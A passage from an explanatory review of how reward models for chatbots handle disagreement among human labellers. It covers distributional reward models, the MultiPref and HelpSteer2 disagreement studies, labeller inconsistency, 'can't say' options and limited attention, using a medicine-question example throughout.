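when there are many possible answers. At β = 5, where people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, this comes to about 2.5. The trained model could then deliver only 40% of the achievable value. Nash learning meets this limit exactly. For the Borda count, the researchers could prove only a ceiling equal to the square of that number, about 6.4, and they showed that its true worst case is always above the limit. Standard training can do far worse still when it has to keep the language model close to its starting point and the compared answers are unlike the ones the model usually gives.

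The example behind the limit resembles the Pell Grant example. A small minority values one answer highly and the others not at all, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from every answer except that one. People who barely care choose almost at random, so the minority's consistent votes can offset the majority's slight lean, leaving every comparison evenly split and the best answer indistinguishable from the others.

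Copeland, maximin and Nash learning help in the three-answer example, where they all choose C and the Borda count chose D. They don't help with the medicine question, where they all choose A because it wins 80 to 20 and they have no other information. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a model whose behaviour reflects the population in proportion. On the medicine question, such a model might give the technical answer a fifth of the time, but because it wouldn't know the asker's job, most of those answers would go to laypeople.

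### A score with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a distributional reward model, which outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the network gives an answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the scores follow a normal distribution. When a labeller prefers a to b, the training loss is

−ln Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that about 92% of labellers will choose a. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts about 64%. A split vote can therefore mean either that the two answers have similar mean scores or that labellers disagree widely about at least one of them.

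A single comparison can't distinguish these, but comparisons with other answers can. If an answer sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones, the model needs a wide spread of scores to explain those results. The spread should remain however many comparisons the developer adds, because it doesn't represent uncertainty from having too little data. A second, categorical version of the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced values across the score range, so the spread need not be bell-shaped.

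The researchers first tried both on an artificial problem in which each answer is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value is the number itself. From 0.8 up, its value is equally likely to be double the number or zero. The expected utility always equals the number, so 1 is the best answer. The model with standard training instead scored answers just below 0.8 highest, as the Borda count predicts, because an answer there wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the answer 1 wins only about 55%. The distributional models gave widely spread scores to answers above 0.8, where the hidden context matters.

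To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers calculated

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's spread)

An r² of 1 would mean that the text accounts for all the variation in value, and a lower r² means that more of the variation comes from hidden context. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. For both models, the lower r² on the combined labels showed that context was missing, although neither model was given any information about the two labelling instructions.

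However, the number is hard to interpret alone. The categorical model's 0.53 came from labels with a single objective, while the other model's 0.53 came from the mixture. A developer would need to compare datasets using the same type of model, and a low figure wouldn't reveal what the missing context was. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detection the method's main use. Wide spreads should prompt developers to re-examine their data and perhaps record more of the context.

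### Choosing the answer with the better bad case

The researchers also used the spread to make the reward model cautious. They scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of its predicted scores fall below, instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus about 2.3 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 because the two labelling instructions lead to different judgements of it. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is about −1.5, compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

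All the models in this table learned from the merged labels:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best result, the preference for harmful replies fell from 25.1% to 13.4%, a difference of 22 of the 187 pairs, while helpfulness accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their mean scores. The researchers only scored existing replies, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the new rewards would behave.

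Caution suits this test because a reply that one group of labellers considers dangerous is usually worth avoiding. It suits the medicine question less well. Suppose a mean-and-variance model somehow learned the true means and standard deviations, which are 5.0 and 2.0 for A and 5.2 and 2.4 for B. The cautious scores would be about 0.3 for A and −0.4 for B, so the model would choose A. Yet A is worth only 1 point to clinicians, while B is worth at least 4 to everyone. B has the wider spread only because it is so good for clinicians, but under a normal distribution that spread lowers its cautious score just as a risk of harm would.

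Separate spreads also don't record which values occur together. If the model drew a value for A and a value for B independently, A would win only when the draws were 6 and 4, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In fact 80% of labellers choose A, because whoever values A at 6 also values B at 4. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticises distributional models for this. Two answers that each annoy half of all users have the same spreads whether they annoy the same half or opposite halves. The paper accepts that this matters less for single replies than for tasks with many steps, where the same people could lose out every time.

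Their method keeps a collection of complete reward functions, each of which should suit one group of labellers. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons in a random order. At each comparison, it drops the candidates that disagree, unless all the remaining ones do. It repeats this with new orders to get different survivors, then varies the survivors slightly and tests them again. On the same test of harmful replies, the collection's average score was higher for the harmful reply in 17.6% of pairs. Scoring more cautiously, by the collection's tenth percentile, reduced this to 15.0%, with 65.7% accuracy on helpfulness. The categorical model's rate was still lower, at 13.4%, a difference of three pairs.

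The original results date from 2023, and Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's reward models. The researchers also created the disagreement by merging data labelled under two different instructions. Zhang and colleagues later tested distributional models on disagreements between labellers who had all received the same task.

More recent theory gives the model some of the missing context. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the analysis by Gölz and colleagues to chatbots that know something about each user, for instance from saved settings. Their method learns from one comparison per user and gives different answers to different groups, which may overlap. It matches the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1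 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, as laypeople and clinicians each do in the medicine example. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the guarantee is no better than before.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. The people who compared the coffees were also the ones who would drink them, but a contractor may vote while picturing someone else, such as a nurse, as the asker. It is then more useful to record the asker the contractor had in mind, because recording the contractor's own job or settings would put the vote in the wrong group.

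## Two chat datasets with several labels for each comparison

To study disagreement that arises naturally, unlike that in HH-RLHF's merged labels, researchers need several people's choices between the same two chatbot answers. Public datasets rarely included these, since most had one labeller per pair or gave only a combined verdict. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two existing datasets, with help from the datasets' makers.

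In MultiPref, four labellers judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Each labeller either marked one answer as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a difference of 2 or more as significant. Most of the prompts in both datasets came from real conversations with chatbots.

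Zhang and colleagues count preferences as diverging when labellers disagree about which answer is better, unless all of them called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeller found the first answer significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better. HelpSteer2's makers had left high-disagreement examples out of their main release.

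### Ten likely causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten kinds. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
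| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt leaves out facts that the best answer depends on. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Someone who wants to practise database commands needs the second answer, but a labeller can only guess that the user wants this.

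Complexity is the closest match to the ibuprofen example, because the two answers assume readers with different amounts of background knowledge. In one pair, the user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One answer explained the problem Schrödinger saw in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other covered only the theory's absurd consequences. The prompt strongly suggests a beginner, but the labellers still disagreed. They may have pictured beginners with different schooling, or chosen the explanation they would rather read themselves.

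Whether a labeller prefers a refusal can also depend on who they think is asking. A user asked what to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refused while the other answered enthusiastically. The refusal is useless to a game designer, but a labeller who suspects that the game is a cover story may prefer it. Other labellers may have a view of what a chatbot should discuss that no fact about the user would change. In MultiPref, disputes between two refusals were four times as common as disputes between a refusal and an answer, and HelpSteer2 had none. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so these frequencies reflect the choice of prompts as much as the labellers.

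Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from labelling errors. Their evidence against labelling errors is stronger than their evidence for individual preferences. Length, the most common cause of disagreement, could reflect either a labeller's taste or an assumption about the user's situation. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. A labeller who chose the shorter one might like short answers, or might have pictured the user standing in a shop.

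The researchers inferred all these causes from the text, without asking the labellers. To check the categories, three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure counted only exact matches between two researchers' lists of causes for a pair. Agreement was 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that allowed partial matches.

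So different readers find roughly the same causes, but they could all be wrong about why a labeller voted as they did. Readers can see the length and format of the responses, but not who the labeller imagined was asking. The table may therefore undercount splits caused by hidden context, and it can't show what share of splits recording that context would remove.

### Experts and crowd workers

MultiPref allows one indirect test of whether labellers tend to picture askers like themselves. Two of the four labellers for each pair were ordinary crowd workers and two were screened experts, so if labellers do this, the two groups should disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha regards this as a minimum, since pairs on which each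 group agrees internally are probably easier than the rest.

But the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs, counting ties as a verdict. MultiPref was built on the assumption that labellers within a group would not vary. Knowing that a labeller is an expert leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, and it doesn't show whether that expert was judging for another expert or for a layperson.

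### Confident scores for divided pairs

An ideal reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are split between them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models do this by training two Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. One learned from the majority label for each pair, and the other from every individual label as a separate training example.

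They then gave both models 500 pairs that neither had seen. For each pair, they calculated the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the answer with the higher score. The table gives the average for each type of pair:

| Labels on the test pair | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 |
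| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority verdicts was about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. In a diverging MultiPref pair, at most three of the four labellers can have chosen the same answer, so the model's average confidence of 0.798 was higher than the largest possible vote share, 0.75. Training on every label lowered this average to 0.663, which would be reasonable for a divided pair, but it lowered confidence on the agreed pairs just as much.

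Training on every label should make the score gap match the vote share, but only for pairs whose votes the model has learned from. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people would split, and it can express this only through one score per answer. Strongly diverging pairs may have received the most confident scores because their answers differ so much, as a refusal and a full reply do, and the model turned that difference in content into a large difference in score.

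On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority verdicts was less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones, at 0.722 against 0.751. The difference is in the right direction but too small to be of much use.

Using an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a standard prompt for judging two answers, it named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. It separated the two groups somewhat better on HelpSteer2, where it named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Jha tested three newer open models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who replaces labellers with such a judge would therefore get one side of many disputes and lose the evidence that people disagreed.

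*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a smaller test. It asked three labellers to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs from six datasets. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, but at 0.57 on the 106 prompts with several.

To improve the correlation on the 106 prompts, they had a larger language model judge every training pair ten times. They changed the training loss to require a wider score gap where the ten judgements agreed, and the correlation rose to 0.63. This is cheaper than hiring ten people, but ten judgements from one model may all rest on the same assumption about who is asking. On the medicine question, all ten could favour the plain answer.

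### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues also built a new version of the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Both versions give each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The original learned only from which answer won, while the new one also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant.

It treats a labeller's verdict as depending on the difference between the values they give to A and B. Across labellers, this difference follows a normal distribution with

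mean = μ(A) − μ(B)
variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. The model predicts what share of labellers will give each of the five verdicts, and training moves the predicted shares towards the recorded ones.

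Suppose two answers have the same mean. If both standard deviations are 0.3 and ρ is 0, the model predicts that 76% of labellers will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call a tie and 24% will significantly prefer each answer. A Bradley-Terry model would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases. The strength labels let the new model distinguish indifference from real disagreement, even on a single pair.

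Preference strength is an imperfect signal, though. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an audit of HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, that withheld one labeller's verdict at a time. When the remaining labellers agreed on a winner, the stronger their preferences were, the more likely the withheld labeller was to agree. But the audit could not show whether strong preferences come from a larger difference in quality or from less noise in people's judgements.

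The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers similarly. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of labellers who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, so it can never be negative. In the medicine question, however, the true correlation is negative, because the askers who value A more value B less. With the true standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.4, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 4.4, but the formula gives at most 3.1. The model could reach 4.4 only by exaggerating the spread of one or both answers.

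### How well the model finds divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how well each reward model detected disagreement by using it to rank test pairs by how likely labellers were to be strongly divided over them. For a Bradley-Terry model, a smaller score gap counted as a sign of division. For the mean-and-variance models, both close means and wide spreads counted.

They scored the rankings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen undivided one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the table, accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the answer a labeller chose.

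| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Original mean and variance | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

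The new model was as accurate as Bradley-Terry and better at finding divided pairs. Using the Bradley-Terry score gap to find them was slightly worse than guessing, because Bradley-Terry models tended to be more confident on divided pairs. The original distributional method detected some division but was much less accurate. The new model allows for correlation and also learns from ties and preference strength, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

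The five-way model predicts the distribution of labellers' ratings from 1 to 5, and classes an answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s. It was the best detector on HelpSteer2, though its accuracy was slightly lower. It needs ratings of individual answers, which MultiPref doesn't have.

An AUROC of 0.615 is a real improvement but a low score for a detector. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 pairs are strongly divided, close to the rate in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 100 that the detector rates most likely to be divided. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and undivided pairs, about 20 of the flagged pairs will be divided, compared with 11 if the developer picked at random. About 80 flagged pairs will be false alarms, and the detector will miss about 90 divided pairs.

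That could be good enough for deciding where to pay for extra labellers, since a false alarm only adds a few more judgements. It isn't good enough for automatically removing pairs from the training data, or for having a chatbot ask a clarifying question whenever the detector fires. Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the split came from taste, an error or an assumption about the user, so someone still has to look at the pair.

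Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of review on WildBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 real user requests on which an AI judge scores chatbots. They used the five-way model to predict how divisive five leading chatbots' answers to each request would be, then read the 50 requests with the most divisive predicted answers. In 21 cases, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the request was underspecified. They recommend removing such requests, because a judge that always picks a winner penalises chatbots for reasonable policies such as refusing or asking what the user meant. They don't give the same counts for ordinary requests, so it is hard to say how much better the ranking was at finding such cases than picking 50 requests at random.

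### Other ways to learn the spread

A normal distribution may be the wrong shape for these disagreements. In the medicine example, the plain answer is worth 6 to some people and 1 to others, but a normal distribution would put most of its weight on values in between, which nobody holds. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, reanalysed the ratings in HelpSteer2 and found that 28% of answers had helpfulness scores in separate clusters, while 24% had both low and high scores. Each answer has so few ratings that a gap can easily appear by chance, so this is weaker evidence of distinct camps than Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had, who used far more judgements of each item.

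Their reward model can produce a distribution of any shape. It starts from a random number and uses the prompt and the answer to refine it in steps into a score. Repeating this from 32 different random numbers gives 32 scores, which may form several clusters. The scores formed several clusters for 37.6% of answers on which labellers' helpfulness ratings differed by no more than a point, and for 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings. Used as a yes-or-no test for polarised ratings, this has an AUROC of about 0.63. Finding divided pairs is a different task, but the result suggests that the shape of the distribution was not the main obstacle.

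Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point to a different obstacle. Choices alone cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling them all leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They trained ordinary mean-and-variance models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found them about as good as Bradley-Terry models. The means and spreads were also strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the mean. The fixed cut-offs in the model by Zhang and colleagues set the scale, which may partly explain why it did better than the original.

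Fang and colleagues' own solution adds two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one. If its quality is normally distributed, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation 1.

Such labels are rare in existing data, so the ones used here came from another reward model or from AI judges. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a small model trained on MultiPref with labels from one of the judges reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the ordinary mean-and-variance model and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, Bradley-Terry did slightly better, at 59.3% against 58.2%. The extra labels clearly carry information about quality. They carry less information about human disagreement,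 because they come from one machine score per answer. A judge that always scores answers as if for a layperson will never produce a label that reflects a nurse's needs.

### Treating the minority as unreliable

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the same two datasets but interpret the disagreement differently. They assume that each pair has a hidden true verdict, which may be a tie, and that some labellers report it more reliably than others. Their algorithm estimates the verdicts from the labels, then estimates each labeller's reliability from how well their labels match those verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then drops pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and gives less weight to any remaining pair on which reliable labellers disagree.

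The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Language models trained on the filtered data did better on most benchmarks. For example, the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its about 1,000 labellers, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the labeller. The reliability scores for that dataset are therefore for six positions, not for individual people.

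The improvements show that divided pairs can be poor training data when a model must learn a single verdict from them, but not that the minority was mistaken. Both benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, rely on AI judges, and the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner about as often on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

If five equally reliable labellers split four to one on the medicine question, the method would train on the plain answer with about 72% of the weight of a unanimous pair. It would also lower its estimate of the dissenter's reliability, so a labeller who often thinks of clinicians would lose influence across the whole dataset, including on questions where the clinician's view matters most.

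## Asking the same labeller twice, or letting them abstain

Huang and colleagues lower a labeller's weight without checking whether the labeller would make the same choice again. Repeating the comparison would show this, and a "can't say" button would show how many labellers had no preference. Most preference datasets have neither. Saravanan and colleagues worked out what each would add to ordinary votes.

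### What an 80/20 vote leaves open

In their model, a labeller may prefer A, prefer B, or have no answer, perhaps because the two seem equal or impossible to compare. A form with only two buttons makes labellers with no answer choose anyway, and the model assumes that they toss a fair coin. A labeller's lean is their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, so it runs from 1 for someone who always prefers A to −1 for someone who always prefers B. Three numbers then describe a group of labellers:

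μ = the average lean
τ = the variance of the lean from one labeller to another
α = the average chance of having no answer

Saravanan and colleagues call τ persistent disagreement. Forced choices reveal only μ, because the share of votes for A is (1 + μ) / 2. They proved that the same votes fit every combination of τ and α for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

On the medicine question, 80% of votes go to the plain answer A, so μ is 0.6. Up to 40% of labellers could have had no answer, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.64. If the full 40% had no answer, every vote for B came from a coin toss, so nobody prefers B.

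The fair coin is a generous assumption. If undecided labellers tend to press the first button, the votes don't reveal even the average lean.

### Disagreeing with oneself

Let p be a labeller's chance of pressing A, and P the average of p over all labellers. Two different labellers disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). One labeller who answers twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2P − 2 × (average of p²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

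2P(1 − P) − 2P + 2 × (average of p²) = 2 × (average of p² − P²) = 2 × (variance of p)

The lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance τ is four times the variance of p. Therefore

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ / 2

For an 80/20 vote, two randomly chosen labellers disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If each labeller has a stable reason, nobody changes their answer when asked again, and τ is 0.64. If the split is pure noise, labellers disagree with themselves as often as with one another, and τ is 0.

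| What produced the 80/20 vote | Disagreement between people | Disagreement within a person | "Can't say", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A four times in five | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick B | 0.32 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% waver evenly | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% have no answer | 0.32 | 0.20 | 40% |

A developer can't tell the last two rows apart by asking the same labeller twice, or the first three apart by adding a "can't say" button, so they need both to learn τ and α.

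### Denoise, personalise or query

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule based on the two numbers. If α is above a threshold, the developer should query, by asking for more information or abstaining. If α is low but τ is above its threshold, the developer should personalise. If both are low, the developer should denoise, treating the disagreement as error and averaging it out.

They tested the rule on simulated labellers, with both thresholds at 0.15. The comparisons called for different actions but had matching vote shares. With 512 ordinary votes per comparison, the rule did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify the comparisons that called for personalising, and adding abstentions let it identify those that called for querying. It reliably chose all three actions only when it had both. Because the simulated labellers followed the model's own assumptions, the test checks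 the mathematics but doesn't show whether people behave this way.

The amount of data needed is also a problem. For one comparison with the values in that simulation, the paper's formula guarantees the right action with 95% probability only after about 36,000 ordinary votes, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the extra button. The simulation needed far fewer, but real datasets have perhaps one to five labels per comparison. A developer could realistically estimate only the average τ over many comparisons, which works because the half-gap formula also holds for averages. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 job.

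The rule doesn't account for labellers who always picture a clinician. They raise τ just as a difference in taste would, so the rule wrongly leads to personalising.

The opposite error occurs when labellers imagine a new user each time. Suppose every labeller pictures a clinician on a random fifth of occasions, and picks B on those occasions and A on the rest. A labeller's two answers then differ with probability 0.32, and τ is 0. The rule therefore leads to denoising, even though every vote had a good reason. The model treats whatever drives a labeller's choice as fixed between the two answers, but the imagined user may change.

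A "can't say" button might work better here, because a labeller who notices that the choice depends on who is asking can press it. People do use such options. In the votes that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, 31% of contests were declared ties. But a tie could mean "equally good" or "it depends", and only the second calls for a clarifying question. Separate buttons would distinguish the two, but they wouldn't help when a labeller pictures the asker as a clinician without noticing.

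### People who changed their scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of ratings. One was PRISM, the source of the earlier example about the South African president. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how they rated up to four models' opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying number from 1 to 100. The other was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 US labellers rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

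The researchers matched similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is close to the rate in a pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. That pool may include different models' answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

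For 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, filtering out inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The researchers measured inconsistency without repeating any items. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variance of a labeller's ratings within a theme by the variance of equally large random sets of that labeller's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a labeller's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which they treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

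A labeller who reads carefully could also have a high ratio. Someone who rates a question about avoiding self-injury 10 and a request for methods 90 varies a lot within the theme, while someone who rates both 90 looks consistent. The more consistent half of labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labellers tend to be more permissive. The measure itself may create part of this link, because a labeller who rates every prompt on a dangerous theme near 100 varies little within that theme.

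To see how filtering changes verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or give a figure for dropping half of the labellers at random, which would also change some verdicts on closely split prompts. The result is good evidence that the choice of labellers matters, but weaker evidence that the removed labellers had no real preferences. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

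### No preference, or a different context

In PRISM, some participants rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average. They left out repeats with similar scores, so the cases don't show how common such changes are.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive. They put four down to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. They based these judgements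 on the content, without asking the participants.

The exact match covered the prompt, answer and model, but not the earlier conversation or the other answers on the screen. A participant might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside three broken replies and 50 beside three friendlier ones. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some participants may not have moved the slider.

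A changed context could also explain some of the PluriHarms results. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of labellers' ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, the first prompt is a question about how a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them". In the second, someone studying penetration testing asks for detailed steps. One labeller rated them 93 and 12. The researchers call this a reaction to surface wording, but the two prompts describe different people, and the labeller may have trusted one more than the other. Trust is a weaker explanation for another labeller's ratings of 100 and 0 on two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, because neither request describes the asker.

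A person's changes of mind can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then do it again months later. The second time, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was similar, but shifted by one step. This was only one reader doing a very different task, but it shows that people who disagree with their own earlier labels are not necessarily answering at random.

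The distinction matters when a developer filters out inconsistent labellers. Suppose half of the labellers never think of clinicians, and the other half picture one 40% of the time. Together they still split 80/20 on the medicine question. When asked twice, the first half always choose A, while the second half contradict themselves 48% of the time. A developer who keeps only the consistent half gets a unanimous vote for A and loses every labeller who had considered a clinician.

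### Differences that labellers overlook

A labeller can also waver because an important difference is hard to see. Xing models this as

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × difference in value

The default covers habits such as favouring the first answer or the longer one. The difference in value is what the labeller would see after full consideration. With no default, a difference in value of 0.2 with attention of 1 and a difference of 4 with attention of 0.05 both give A about 55% of the votes. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the answers are close in value, and the second hard because the difference is hidden.

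Suppose the technical answer about ibuprofen recommended a dangerous dose halfway through a long paragraph. Labellers who skimmed it might change their choice when asked twice, or press "can't say" if they had that option. Saravanan and colleagues' rule would then call for denoising or querying, but these labellers need more time or help with checking. More votes are a poor substitute because, when attention is low, the number needed to find the better answer grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

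Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, 60% of labellers prefer the best of three answers to the middle one, and 60% prefer it to the worst. The middle answer's advantage over the worst is more obvious, so 88% choose the middle answer in that comparison. Its average win rate is therefore 64%, against 60% for the best answer, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the middle answer first.

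Xing looked for signs of this in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes. If a single score for each chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds of X beating Y and of Y beating Z would add up to the log-odds of X beating Z. Departures from this pattern made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, a small but statistically significant difference. Xing cautions that pooling many voters and prompts can also produce such departures, so the test doesn't show that inattention caused them.

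### Three answers, or two labels from one person

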